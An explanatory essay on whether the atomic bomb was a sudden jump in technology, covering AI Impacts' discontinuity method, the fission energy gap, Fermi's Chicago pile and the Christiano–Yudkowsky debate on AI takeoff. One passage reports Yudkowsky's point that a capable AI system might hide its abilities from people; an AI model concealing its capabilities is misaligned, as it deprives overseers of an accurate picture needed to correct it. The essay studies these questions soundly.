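# Was the atomic bomb a sudden jump in technology, and what does it imply about jumps in AI?

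## The question and the terms it needs

The first atomic bombs, which the United States built during the Second World War and dropped on Japan in August 1945, took their energy from nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. Earlier explosives, from gunpowder to TNT (a standard military explosive of the period), took theirs from chemical reactions. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Katja Grace, 2015) reports that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT by weight, and that by 1945 the best one was 4,500 times as powerful. Grace leads AI Impacts, a small research group that gathers historical evidence on how artificial intelligence may develop.

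Measured by explosive energy per dollar, the atomic bomb was unremarkable. Engineers state the energy of an explosion as the weight of TNT that would release the same energy, called its TNT equivalent. AI Impacts, in *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, estimated that in 1946 one more bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, against about $10,400 for a ton of actual TNT at 1920 prices (both in 2014 dollars). The evidence for these figures is thin, but it gives no sign of a leap. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a short essay, opens by calling the bomb the "marquee example" of rapid technological change, then observes that wartime bombs cost about as much to make, per unit of explosive energy, as conventional explosives did.

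The atomic bomb interests people who study advanced AI because they disagree about how suddenly very powerful AI will arrive. If technologies sometimes leap far beyond their earlier course, AI might do so too, and governments and developers might get little warning. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), advanced AI that came with a large jump would arguably be more likely to shift power between groups, to arrive sooner than forecasters predicted, and to be disruptive and dangerous. Extending today's trends to see when they reach human level would be of little use, so researchers would have to focus instead on how to prepare and what could serve as a warning.

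Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across most intellectual work. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also raises the concern that a jump would make it easier for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, because without a large jump rivals would have systems nearly as good. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, experts and government officials regularly compare the birth of nuclear weapons to the possible arrival of AI that surpasses people in every field.

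### What counts as a jump

A discontinuity is a jump that puts a technology many years ahead of its earlier trend, so claiming one requires choosing a measure and a trend to extend. AI Impacts gives the size of a jump in years. It calculates how long progress at the old rate would have taken to get from the last record to the new one, then subtracts the time that actually passed. For example, if the last record was 600 units five years ago, progress had run at 2 units a year, and the new invention reaches 800, then 100 years' worth of progress has happened in 5, and the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counts anything from 10 to 100 years as moderate and 100 years or more as large. Separately, it calls a discontinuity robust if it judges, admittedly subjectively, that the earlier trend was regular enough for the new point to be a clear break.

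The same technology can be a discontinuity on one measure and not on another. Suppose that the best battery on the market stores 100 units of energy per kilogram, and that this record has risen by 2 units a year for decades. Five years later, when the trend would have reached 110, a company sells a battery that stores 400. The gain of 300 units would have taken 150 years at the old rate, so the new battery is 145 years ahead of the trend, a large discontinuity. Now suppose that the record for energy stored per dollar was 50 units, rising by 1 a year, and that the new battery stores 56 because it needs expensive materials. That is six years of progress in five, which AI Impacts would not count as a discontinuity. The new battery would matter a great deal to an aircraft designer, who needs batteries to be light, but hardly at all to the owner of a warehouse full of backup batteries, who cares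 mainly about price.

Whether a record contains a discontinuity depends on the assumed trend as much as on the measure. AI Impacts looked at the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest line-of-battle ships between 1637 and 1876. The series contains eleven discontinuities of ten years or more if one assumes that tonnage grew by a constant amount or a constant percentage each year, but none if one fits a hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. The *Great Eastern*, a giant civilian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the percentage trend and 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one.

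Some kinds of measure also jump more often than others. AI Impacts sorted the 38 trends it studied by how close each measure comes to what people want from the technology. At one end it put "features", good qualities that fall well short of the whole purpose, such as the size of a ship. Of the 16 trends in features of usable products, 13 had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. Six other trends tracked something nearer to a product's purpose, such as the cotton one person can gin in a day. Two of those six had a discontinuity, and neither discontinuity was large. The samples are small, and AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the proportions are weak evidence about technology in general. They still make the bomb look less unusual, because energy per kilogram fits the description of a feature, whereas AI Impacts gives the cost-effectiveness of explosives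 as an example of a measure that approximates overall value.

It is also easy to manufacture a jump by picking a measure that starts at zero. When a firm makes the first scooter of a new brand, the number of such scooters in the world rises from zero to one, which is more progress than in all of previous history. AI Impacts sets such cases aside as common and uninteresting. The energy released by man-made nuclear explosions would be a measure of this type, since it was zero until 1945. A useful measure has to be one that somebody cared about and that people were already making progress on.

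AI Impacts collected its cases to find a base rate, which is how often something happens in a set of comparable cases and can serve as a starting estimate for a new one. It found ten events that produced a large and robust discontinuity on at least one measure. It treats the resulting frequency as a loose upper bound because of how it chose the trends. It found no argument for a large discontinuity in AI convincing enough to raise its estimate above what it calls the extremely low base rate for all technologies, but it considers the question open.

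The word "abrupt" can also cause confusion because it covers two kinds of change, which Grace distinguished. The first happens inside one device. A lump of fissile material does very little until there is enough of it, and then a chain reaction runs through it far faster than any person can act. The second is historical, a change in what humanity could build, such as the leap in explosive power between 1940 and 1945. Grace argued that the sudden behaviour of the single device explains only a tiny part of the historical leap, and that AI writers who invoke the chain reaction have usually been talking about the device. AI Impacts uses "discontinuity" to mean the historical kind.

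### Takeoff, gradual or abrupt

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or transforms the economy. AI Impacts describes it loosely as the passage from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. *Takeoff*, by the French AI-safety centre CeSIA, distinguishes it from timelines, which concern when advanced AI will arrive. Someone can expect such AI in three years and still expect a gradual takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Later writers have mostly cared less about duration than about what comes just before the strongest systems.

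On the gradual-takeoff view, which other writers call a slow or soft takeoff, slightly weaker AI will already have had large effects before the strongest AI arrives. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out than the thing itself, so someone will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extraordinarily capable AI would still be extraordinary, and would change economies and armies almost as much. By the time the strongest system appears, people will have been through a good deal of upheaval and will know that something is going on.

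The abrupt-takeoff view, also called fast or hard takeoff, holds that the decisive AI system will not be preceded by slightly weaker systems with nearly as much impact. Its best-known defender is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has written about the dangers of AI for decades. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute, reports that he expects more computing power and the AI's own contributions to AI research to carry machines from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability in anything from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts the clock. His view allows for smooth progress on some measures. In Astral Codex Ten's illustration, an AI's effective IQ triples every year, and the rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper about a benchmark, while the rise from 66 to 200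 changes society completely. A historian who later found the right measure would draw a smooth curve through both years. Yudkowsky counts the atomic bomb among his precedents for abrupt takeoff.

The two views imply different priorities for work now. If takeoff is gradual, Astral Codex Ten points out, developers can test systems slightly below human level, see how they misbehave and correct them, and governments will have visible reasons to act. Many firms and states will share control of the outcome, so it makes sense to build the capacity to steer public and corporate policy. If takeoff is abrupt, transformative AI may arrive while the conventional view is still that it is thirty years away. Researchers would then need to have worked out in advance, without trial and error, how to make such a system safe, and whoever built the first one would control the future.

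### Christiano's test

Christiano proposed a test that makes views like these easier to compare. Takeoff is gradual if world economic output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He also expects an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. For example, takeoff would count as gradual if output grew by 20% a year for four years, which slightly more than doubles it, and then doubled again in the fifth year. It would count as abrupt if output grew by 3% a year until a year in which it doubled.

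Even a gradual takeoff would be fast in ordinary terms, as Christiano himself says. World output now takes about 25 years to double, which is just under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, more than six times the present rate, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano expects a gradual takeoff to end in explosive growth, and Yudkowsky also expects an explosion of some kind. They disagree mostly about what the world will look like in the years before it. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano still gives abrupt takeoff a chance of about one in three.

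His test uses a number that statisticians already publish, but it may not be the right one. On *LessWrong*, an online forum where much of this debate has taken place, *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. AI could improve steadily for years while its part remained too small to move the total. Output would then barely change until AI was close to transformative, and a technology that had developed gradually would fail the test. Yudkowsky, on the other side of the debate, similarly objects that regulators might keep useful AI off the market, or a capable system might hide its abilities, and in either case world output would stay on its old path until it was too late to matter. As with the batteries, progress can be smooth on one measure and sudden on another.

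### The dates

According to Grace (2015), *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, physicists generally came to believe that a bomb was plausible in about 1939, within months of the discovery of fission. The first test came some six years later. The argument about AI has taken longer, and much of it has happened in blog posts. AI Impacts began with explosives and published its page on them on the last day of 2014, before it had a general investigation to include the page in. Grace (2020) then reported on the finished set of cases, which covered 37 trends at the time.

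| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Chemists in Berlin discover nuclear fission |
| July 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb, in New Mexico |
| August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky debates the economist Robin Hanson, who expects gradual change, on the speed of an AI revolution |
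| December 2014 to February 2015 | AI Impacts publishes its first pages on explosives and on discontinuities |
| February 2018 | Christiano publishes *Takeoff speeds* |
| April 2020 | Grace reports ten large, robust discontinuities |
| Late 2021 | MIRI publishes the written exchanges between Yudkowsky and Christiano |

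## What physics predicts: an energy gap and a threshold

Two facts of physics underlie the two kinds of abruptness that Grace separated. Splitting an atomic nucleus releases millions of times more energy than a chemical reaction, and this gap determined how large a jump in explosives could be. A nuclear chain reaction also has a threshold. This fact is better known than the energy gap but explains less of the jump. It does help explain why nobody built a weak nuclear bomb first.

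### The energy gap

A chemical reaction rearranges the outer electrons of atoms. Burning one carbon atom releases about four electronvolts of energy. Fission splits the nucleus, where the forces are far stronger, and releases about 200 million electronvolts per atom.

That figure is almost as old as the discovery of fission. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) recounts how the physicist Lise Meitner added up the masses of the fragments of a split uranium atom and found that the total was less than the mass of the original atom. She and her nephew Otto Frisch suggested that the missing mass had turned into energy, and Einstein's formula E = mc² (energy equals mass times the square of the speed of light) gave the amount. According to *Fission energy*, a French explainer on radioactivity, fissioning a ton of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions readily,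 would leave 999 kilograms of matter. By comparison, burning a thousand tons of carbon makes less than a gram disappear.

For explosives the comparison has to be by weight. A TNT molecule happens to weigh nearly as much as a uranium atom (227 atomic units against 235), and its 21 atoms together release about 11 electronvolts when it explodes. Pound for pound, then, fission should beat TNT by a factor of roughly 18 million. The figures that Grace took from Wikipedia in February 2015 agree:

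| Material | Source of energy | Megajoules per kilogram | Compared with TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | Chemical | 3 | 0.7 times |
| TNT | Chemical | 4.6 | 1 |
| Wood | Chemical | 16.2 | 3.5 times |
| Petrol | Chemical | 44.4 | 10 times |
| Compressed hydrogen | Chemical | 142 | 31 times |
| Tritium | Radioactive decay | 583,529 | 127,000 times |
| Uranium | Fission | 80,620,000 | 17.5 million times |

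TNT stores less energy per kilogram than firewood. It makes a good explosive because it releases its energy very quickly and needs no oxygen from the air. (The figures for wood, petrol and hydrogen are higher than they would be if they included the weight of the oxygen they burn.) Chemists had little room to make a stronger explosive, since all the chemical entries in the table are within a factor of 50 of each other. The table has no entries between hydrogen and tritium, a gap of more than three orders of magnitude. Grace had shortened the list, so the table alone does not prove that the gap is empty, but no chemical explosive could have reached far into it, because each chemical reaction releases only a few electronvolts.

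The first bombs released far less energy for their weight than complete fission would. Complete fission of one kilogram of uranium would match about 17,500 tons of TNT. AI Impacts puts the early bombs at about 20,000 tons each, so little more than a kilogram of material fissioned. If such a bomb was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, it weighed about 4.4 tons, and only about one four-thousandth of that weight fissioned. Much of the rest was casing and other parts. Some was fissile material that did not fission, because the reaction heats the material until it flies apart, which stops the reaction.

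The energy gap was large enough to outweigh all this waste. A bomb a thousand times worse than the first ones would still have beaten TNT by a factor of four or five.

### The threshold

A uranium nucleus that splits also releases two or three neutrons, particles that can split other nuclei. Some of them do, while others escape through the surface or enter atoms that absorb them without splitting. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of fissions that each fission causes. If one generation has N fissions, the next has N × k, and after n generations the number is N × kⁿ.

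Size matters because neutrons escape through the surface. A ball of uranium twice as wide has eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so a smaller share of its neutrons escapes and k is higher. The critical mass is the amount of material at which k reaches 1. It varies with the shape and purity of the material and with what surrounds it.

The table below starts each chain reaction with 1,000 fissions and shows how many happen in a later generation.

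| k | After 100 generations | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 905 | 368 | Fewer than 1 |
| 1.001 | 1,105 | 2,717 | 21.9 million |
| 2 | Fuel gone | Fuel gone | Fuel gone |

For the first hundred generations, it would be hard to tell a reaction with k = 0.999 from one with k = 1.001. By the ten-thousandth, the first has almost died out and the second is some 22,000 times as strong as when it started. With k = 2, about 70 generations would be enough to use up every atom in a kilogram of uranium, and in a bomb that many generations take around a millionth of a second. In each row, the reaction changes by the same factor every generation. The threshold only separates the values of k at which the reaction shrinks from those at which it grows.

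### The Chicago pile

The physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues crossed this threshold in December 1942, in a squash court under the stands of the University of Chicago's stadium. They stacked graphite bricks, many of them holding lumps of uranium, to build a reactor, which they called a pile. Graphite slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium. Strips of cadmium controlled the reaction by absorbing neutrons.

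Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, so a pile has some activity even below the threshold. Each of these neutrons that causes a fission starts a chain with an expected length of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) fissions. That is 10 fissions for k = 0.9, 100 for k = 0.99, and 1,000 for k = 0.999. The pile's activity therefore rises ever faster as k approaches 1, but at any fixed k below 1 it settles at a steady level.

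The measurements followed this pattern. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the growing pile every night and measured its radioactivity in the morning. The foil gave 42 counts a minute with 15 layers in place, 470 with 36, 1,940 with 47 and 12,400 with 54. For the 57th layer, Fermi's table has "divergent" instead of a number.

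From the counts alone, the pile would have seemed to be speeding out of control. Fermi also tracked the square of the pile's effective radius divided by the count, which approaches zero as the count approaches infinity. It fell steadily, from 390 at the 15th layer to 149, 52 and 9.5 at later layers. The extended curve reached zero at about the 56th layer, and the team stopped building one layer beyond that. In this case the threshold was predictable well before anyone reached it, but only because Fermi had a theory that gave him the right quantity to plot.

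During the test on 2 December, a physicist pulled the last control rod out in stages while the others watched a pen trace the neutron count. According to the U.S. Department of Energy history, the count climbed and then levelled off at each stage, once at a spot on the paper that Fermi had pointed to beforehand. In mid-afternoon Fermi asked for the rod to be pulled out another foot and told a colleague, "The trace will climb and continue to climb." The count rose for 28 minutes, until he had the reaction shut down.

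The rod's last movement changed k only slightly, from just under 1 to just over it, and even with all the cadmium out k was about 1.0006. No physical quantity jumped, but the pile's output now kept rising instead of levelling off.

The growth was also slow. Fermi measured the pile's output doubling about once a minute. With one of the control strips a centimetre from the critical position, the output took about four hours to change appreciably. He found the pile rather easy to hold steady by hand. An operator had to move the rod a centimetre or two now and then, mainly to make up for changes in air pressure.

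The reaction grew this slowly because of delayed neutrons. More than 99% of the neutrons from fission come out almost instantly, but about 0.65% come from fragments that release them between a fraction of a second and a minute or so later. Without the delayed neutrons, k in the Chicago pile would have been about 0.994, so the instant neutrons could not sustain the reaction on their own, and its growth had to wait for the delayed ones. If all the neutrons had been instant and k still 1.0006, the output would have doubled in about 1,160 generations. That would take little more than a second at a thousandth of a second per generation, a plausible figure for such a pile. Bombs work far above a k of roughly 1.0065, the level beyond which a chain reaction no longer needs delayed neutrons and a reactor's output can rise too fast for any human operator to control.

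How quickly a chain reaction grows depends on how far past the threshold it is and how long each generation takes, so crossing a threshold does not by itself make something fast.

### Which of the two caused the jump?

AI Impacts concluded that, at face value, the jump in energy per kilogram came from the gap between chemical and nuclear energies, with no direct link to the chain reaction. Grace had given two reasons for this in January 2015. The first is that older explosives also work by chain reactions, so the new element in 1945 was the source of the energy. The second is that progress would have been fast even without a critical mass. Nobody knew that concentrating fissile uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission in 1938, and the first nuclear explosion came less than seven years later. If bombs had started out feeble and improved steadily over those years, each year would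 still have brought about a thousand years of progress at the old rate, since AI Impacts puts the whole jump at around seven thousand years.

Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896, and within a couple of decades physicists understood that atomic nuclei might hold enormous stores of energy. Without a chain reaction, they had no way to extract it. According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the nucleus, thought that radioactive atoms gave up their energy only in small amounts and that talk of controlled production was "moonshine".

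Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, illustrates his point. By the table above, a kilogram of tritium holds over 100,000 times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. But half of any sample takes about twelve years to decay, so the kilogram would give off no more than about a kilowatt, like a small electric heater. Collecting more tritium would never make it explode.

The energy gap therefore existed for decades without affecting the record for explosives. In April 1939 two groups at Columbia University, one of them Fermi's, published measurements showing that uranium gives off extra neutrons when it splits, which meant that a self-sustaining chain reaction might be possible. AI Impacts is right about the size of the jump, which the energy gap explains, but nuclear energy became usable in a bomb only through the chain reaction. The change was sudden because physicists had no intermediate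 method that released a tenth or a hundredth as much energy.

### Why no weak bomb came first

A large gap in what physics allows does not always produce a jump in technology. In her February 2015 post, Grace compared the bomb with jet cars. A car with a turbojet engine seems fundamentally capable of higher speeds than a car with an ordinary engine, yet the first jet cars to beat ordinary ones did not beat them by much. Jet cars were improving faster, so they passed ordinary cars and kept pulling ahead. Grace had heard that this pattern is common, and guessed that people may introduce a new technology as soon as it works at all, before it works well. Nuclear weapons could have followed the same pattern, with early devices that used their energy so inefficiently that they were only as powerful as weak chemical bombs.

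Grace's explanation was the critical mass. Anything that makes a nuclear weapon less powerful for its weight, such as using less fissile material, also wastes more neutrons, and if too many are wasted, the chain reaction can't sustain itself. By contrast, a badly made jet engine still pushes a car a little. Grace concluded that even if people had known about nuclear reactions for hundreds of years and had put a tiny effort into weapons each year, they would have gone from no nuclear weapons to powerful ones at some point, without ever seeing a bomb only slightly better than TNT.

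This seems to conflict with her January post, which gave the dynamics of the chain reaction almost no part in the explanation. The two are compatible if they answer different questions. Development actually took under seven years, so there would have been a jump with or without a critical mass. If it had taken two centuries, the critical mass would have been needed to keep the record flat until the end. Grace called her guesses speculative.

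One reader objected in the comments that very small nuclear weapons do exist. The Davy Crockett, an American weapon of the 1960s, had a yield of about 10 tons of TNT, which is within the range of conventional explosives. The example weakens the claim that a weak nuclear explosion is impossible, but it barely affects the claim about energy per kilogram, because the warhead weighed roughly 25 kilograms and was still about 400 times as powerful as its own weight of TNT. The Davy Crockett also came more than fifteen years after the first bombs. Another commenter replied that the important question is how the difficulty changes with size, since a small weapon that costs as much to make as a large one is no use as a stepping stone.

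Christiano made a similar point about cost in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*. He generally argues that change is gradual because somebody builds a slightly worse version first. That argument fails for nuclear weapons, because it is hard to make one worse except by making it more expensive. Using less fissile material to save money does not produce a cheap, weak bomb, and making the weapon less reliable does not save much. The first version was therefore an expensive one, which the United States had in 1945.

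Christiano therefore thinks that expecting continuous progress doesn't imply a strong prediction about nuclear weapons, and that the case for a jump is much stronger for them than for any other technology. His argument is persuasive about the first bombs, but it depends on fissile material being expensive. A builder with plenty of cheap uranium-235 would have had less reason to care whether a small bomb saved any.

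### Nuclear power had the same gap

A uranium power station gets the same 200 million electronvolts from each fission as a bomb does, and it also needs a critical mass. According to *Nuclear Science*, a guide from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, fissioning one gram of uranium a day yields about a megawatt of heat, as much as burning three tons of coal a day. Uranium therefore yields about three million times as much heat as the same weight of coal.

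No economic jump of that kind followed. Britain opened the first nuclear power station connected to a national grid in 1956, at Calder Hall in Cumbria. According to The Open University, by around 2000 nuclear power supplied about 17% of the world's electricity and nearly 7% of its primary energy, which is energy counted at the source, before conversion into electricity or motion. This growth was substantial, but it took more than forty years, and most of the world's energy still came from other sources.

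Christiano also observes that nuclear power does not seem to have been a major discontinuity, and he notes that war is very sensitive to energy density. A bomber can lift only a few tons, so energy per kilogram decides how much damage it can do. A power station can get as much coal as it needs by train. Its owner cares about the price of electricity, and uranium's light weight does not make the reactor cheaper. Reactors also take years to build and have met public opposition, so their slow spread alone does not show that energy density was worth little to electricity buyers.

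Submarines make a better comparison, because the weight and bulk of fuel matter on board, and so does the air needed to burn it. A diesel submarine of the 1940s had to come up regularly to run its engines and recharge its batteries. The American *Nautilus*, which first sailed under nuclear power in 1955, could stay submerged for weeks.

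## Energy per kilogram: the measured jump

The main evidence that the atomic bomb was a sudden jump is AI Impacts' calculation that it was about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in explosive power per kilogram. Every reasonable change to the inputs still gives a very large jump, but the number of years varies a great deal and means less than it seems to.

### The method

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the method as of December 2019. A researcher picks a measure, finds the best value that had definitely been reached by each date, and decides what trend those values had followed up to the point in question. AI Impacts assumes either a straight line (the same gain every year) or an exponential (the same percentage gain every year), unless the values very clearly follow some other curve. In ambiguous cases it leans towards the exponential.

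The old rate of progress is the average rate between the first and last records of the trend. AI Impacts does not fit a line through all the points, so the records in between affect the rate only through the researcher's choice of trend. The last step converts the jump into years, as in the battery example. Because the conversion subtracts the years that passed, a technology that makes no progress for a century and then catches up with its trend in one step does not count as a jump.

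### The calculation for explosives

AI Impacts compared explosives by their relative effectiveness factor, which is the number of kilograms of TNT that gives the same explosion as one kilogram of the explosive. TNT therefore scores 1. The series starts with gunpowder, at 0.5, in the year 800. The last record before the atomic bomb is hexanitrobenzene, at 1.85, in 1942. Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, scores about 4,500.

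From 800 to 1942, the record energy per kilogram rose by a factor of 3.7, or just under 1.9 doublings in 1,142 years. That is one doubling every 605 years, or about 0.11% growth a year. Three years later, Fat Man released about 2,430 times as much energy per kilogram as hexanitrobenzene, the 1942 record, a gain of 11.25 doublings. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 11.25 × 605 years, so the bomb was about 6,800 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts rounds this to seven thousand.

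An earlier version by Grace (2015) came to "something like 6000 years". She counted fewer than two doublings in 1,100 years and then more than eleven at once, and rounding probably accounts for the difference. In her illustration, an amount of explosive that could blow up one tree stump in the year 800 could blow up more than three in the 1930s and about nine thousand a decade later.

### Changing the inputs

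AI Impacts also tried a straight-line trend and an exponential that leaves out the early gunpowder point, and reports that both still give more than 3,000 years. The record gained 1.35 points in 1,142 years, so on a straight line the next 4,498 points would have taken 3.8 million years. The exponential is therefore the more cautious choice.

Repeating the exponential calculation with other inputs gives the following results.

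| Change to the inputs | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|
| None | 6,800 |
| Little Boy, the Hiroshima bomb, in place of Fat Man | 6,600 |
| RDX, a common wartime explosive, in place of hexanitrobenzene | 7,800 |
| Casings included in the weight of conventional bombs | 7,400 |
| Trend starts with TNT in 1863 | 1,000 |

Fat Man, which AI Impacts calls the first nuclear weapon, was the second that the United States used in war. According to *TNT equivalent*, Little Boy released energy equal to about 15 kilotons (thousand tons) of TNT over Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and Fat Man released about 20 over Nagasaki three days later. Little Boy weighed about 4.4 tons, so it released about 3,400 times as much energy as its own weight of TNT. Using Little Boy instead of Fat Man lowers the result by only a couple of centuries.

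The choice of hexanitrobenzene also matters little. It never became a standard military explosive, but it had the highest relative effectiveness of any explosive before the bomb, so using a weaker one would only widen the gap.

A more serious mismatch is that Fat Man's weight includes the whole bomb, while the figures for conventional explosives cover only the explosive. AI Impacts says this modestly understates the jump. Explosive made up roughly half the weight of an ordinary general-purpose bomb of the period, so counting casings on both sides would halve the conventional figures and add one doubling, or about 600 years, to the jump.

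Fat Man's score is its total energy divided by its weight, but a conventional explosive's score depends partly on how quickly it releases its energy. This is why gunpowder's relative effectiveness is about 0.5, although it holds about 0.65 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT on the figures in the previous section. Such differences might shift a score by a factor of two, which is small compared with a factor of 2,430.

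The choice of starting point makes the most difference. AI Impacts left out many improvements between 800 and 1942, and its series has only five explosives before the bomb. For about a thousand years, no explosive was much stronger than gunpowder. Then, in the 1840s, chemists made nitroglycerin, which is about one and a half times as effective as TNT. The record rose only a little over the next century. An exponential drawn from 800 to 1942 misses both the long flat stretches and the step between them.

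If only the age of modern chemistry is relevant, the trend could start in 1863, when a German chemist first made TNT. Growth from 1 to 1.85 in 79 years is about 0.78% a year, and at that rate the bomb was about 1,000 years ahead. Starting there exaggerates the earlier progress, because nitroglycerin was already stronger than TNT, but the jump is still ten times what AI Impacts requires for a large discontinuity.

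### What "years of progress" means here

The number of years is the size of the jump divided by the old rate of progress, which was close to zero. If explosives had been improving by 10% a year before 1945, the same physical change, a jump by a factor of 2,430, would have put the bomb about 79 years ahead. At 40% a year, roughly the pace at which computer chips improved for decades, the bomb would have been about 20 years ahead, and AI Impacts would have called the jump moderate.

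The American bomb was thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosives, but probably no more than a decade or two ahead of any other country's bomb. The old trend, if extended, reaches 4,500 in about the year 8750, though chemical explosives could never have got there. The world would not have waited long for a bomb without the American programme. Chemists discovered fission in 1938, which gave several governments reason to look into building one, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, with some help from espionage.

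The jump is easier to interpret in doublings. The record doubled fewer than two times in the 1,142 years before the bomb and more than eleven times in the next three years. All the earlier explosives in the series lie between 0.5 and 1.85, so 4,500 would stand out under any plausible trend. In AI Impacts' terms, the discontinuity is robust.

The rate of progress changed as well. By the early 1960s the most efficient American hydrogen bomb released over a thousand times as much energy per kilogram as Fat Man. That is about ten doublings in some fifteen years, compared with one every six centuries under the old trend. Other technologies show a similar pattern. Fifteen of the trends in the AI Impacts collection had sharp changes in growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. A jump is therefore some evidence that further fast progress is coming,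 though this is a quick observation from a small set of trends.

### The bomb among other jumps

Besides its ten large, robust jumps, AI Impacts had by April 2020 found 53 events that produced smaller or less robust ones. Five of the 53 were robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years:

- the warship *Warrior* (1860)
- the Eiffel Tower (1889)
- the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet that broke the air speed record (1956)
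- metal pellets that an American experiment shot into space (1957)
- the Burj Khalifa skyscraper (2009)

The other 48 events departed from trends that were too unclear for the departure to be surprising.

The table lists eight of the ten large jumps. The years are based on either a linear or an exponential trend, whichever looked more likely in each case.

| Event | Measure | Times the previous record | Years ahead |
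|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 4.8 | 8,500 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship tonnage, against the Royal Navy's largest | 6 | 420 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 32 | 2,100 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers across the Atlantic | 4.1 | 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | 1.9 | 130 |
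| First atomic bombs, 1945 | Relative effectiveness of explosives | 2,430 | 6,800 |
| First intercontinental missile, late 1950s | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 35 | 520 |
| A copper-based ceramic, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 2.7 | 140 |

The remaining two are the second transatlantic telegraph (1866) and the Paris Gun (1918), with which Germany shelled Paris from about 75 miles away.

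An Egyptian pyramid was a larger jump than the atomic bomb when measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, because building heights had hardly increased for thousands of years before it. But the bomb multiplied the old record by far more than any other of the ten events. The second telegraph comes next, at about 78 times. The bomb is therefore a poor stand-in for other discontinuities, even large ones, since most of them multiplied a record by less than ten.

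The jumps had various causes, but several happened when a steadily improving technology first became able to compete for a record. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But aeroplanes lacked the range until 1919, when the first to make the crossing averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aeroplane speeds had risen quickly but without a comparable leap, so the jump appears only in the record for crossing the ocean. Long-range missiles caused a jump in the same way, because a missile that coasts most of the way has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross the ocean. Someone who watched the range and speed of rockets in the 1950s could have predicted that jump.

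The critical mass was also a threshold, but the atomic bomb had other unusual features. It drew on a new source of energy, the United States spent far more on it than anyone had spent on explosives research, and by the time physicists understood that it was possible, it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale. Like the bomb, the superconductor rested on recent basic science. Physicists had thought the standard theory ruled out superconduction at more than about 30 degrees Celsius above absolute zero. In 1986 a new class of ceramics reached that limit, and a year later a second material of the same class superconducted at 93 degrees above absolute zero.

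Some of the other jumps mattered less than their size suggests, because the measure captured only one feature. The first transatlantic telegraph took about 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable also failed after about a month. The *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its holds, and it ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired a small shell, wore out its barrels quickly and could hit nothing smaller than a city. Explosive power per kilogram also leaves out the price, but it was close to what an air force wanted, unlike the height of a shell's path.

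### Why the collection gives no base rate

About a third of the trends that AI Impacts studied contained at least one large, robust discontinuity. That share is too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts was looking for discontinuities to learn how hard they are to find and when they arise. It started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, gathered through Facebook, Quora, personal contacts and a bounty on its website, and found more by searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. It then favoured measures with data that were easy to find, and around fifty suggestions are still unexamined or unfinished.

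The share of trends with a jump also depends on how much history each trend covers. The explosives series covers more than eleven centuries, and the series for the height of structures covers about twelve thousand years. Across the whole collection, large robust jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year. That figure understates the rate for a modern technology, because it includes long periods in which almost nobody was trying to improve anything. Most of the discontinuities came after 1800, though this may be partly because later records are better.

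### Sempere's 24%

Estimating a base rate of discontinuities requires a list drawn up for another purpose. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's pages on the history of technology. He read briefly about each and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called the discontinuities big for 12 of the 50 technologies (24%), including nuclear weapons, printing, aviation, radar and the transistor.

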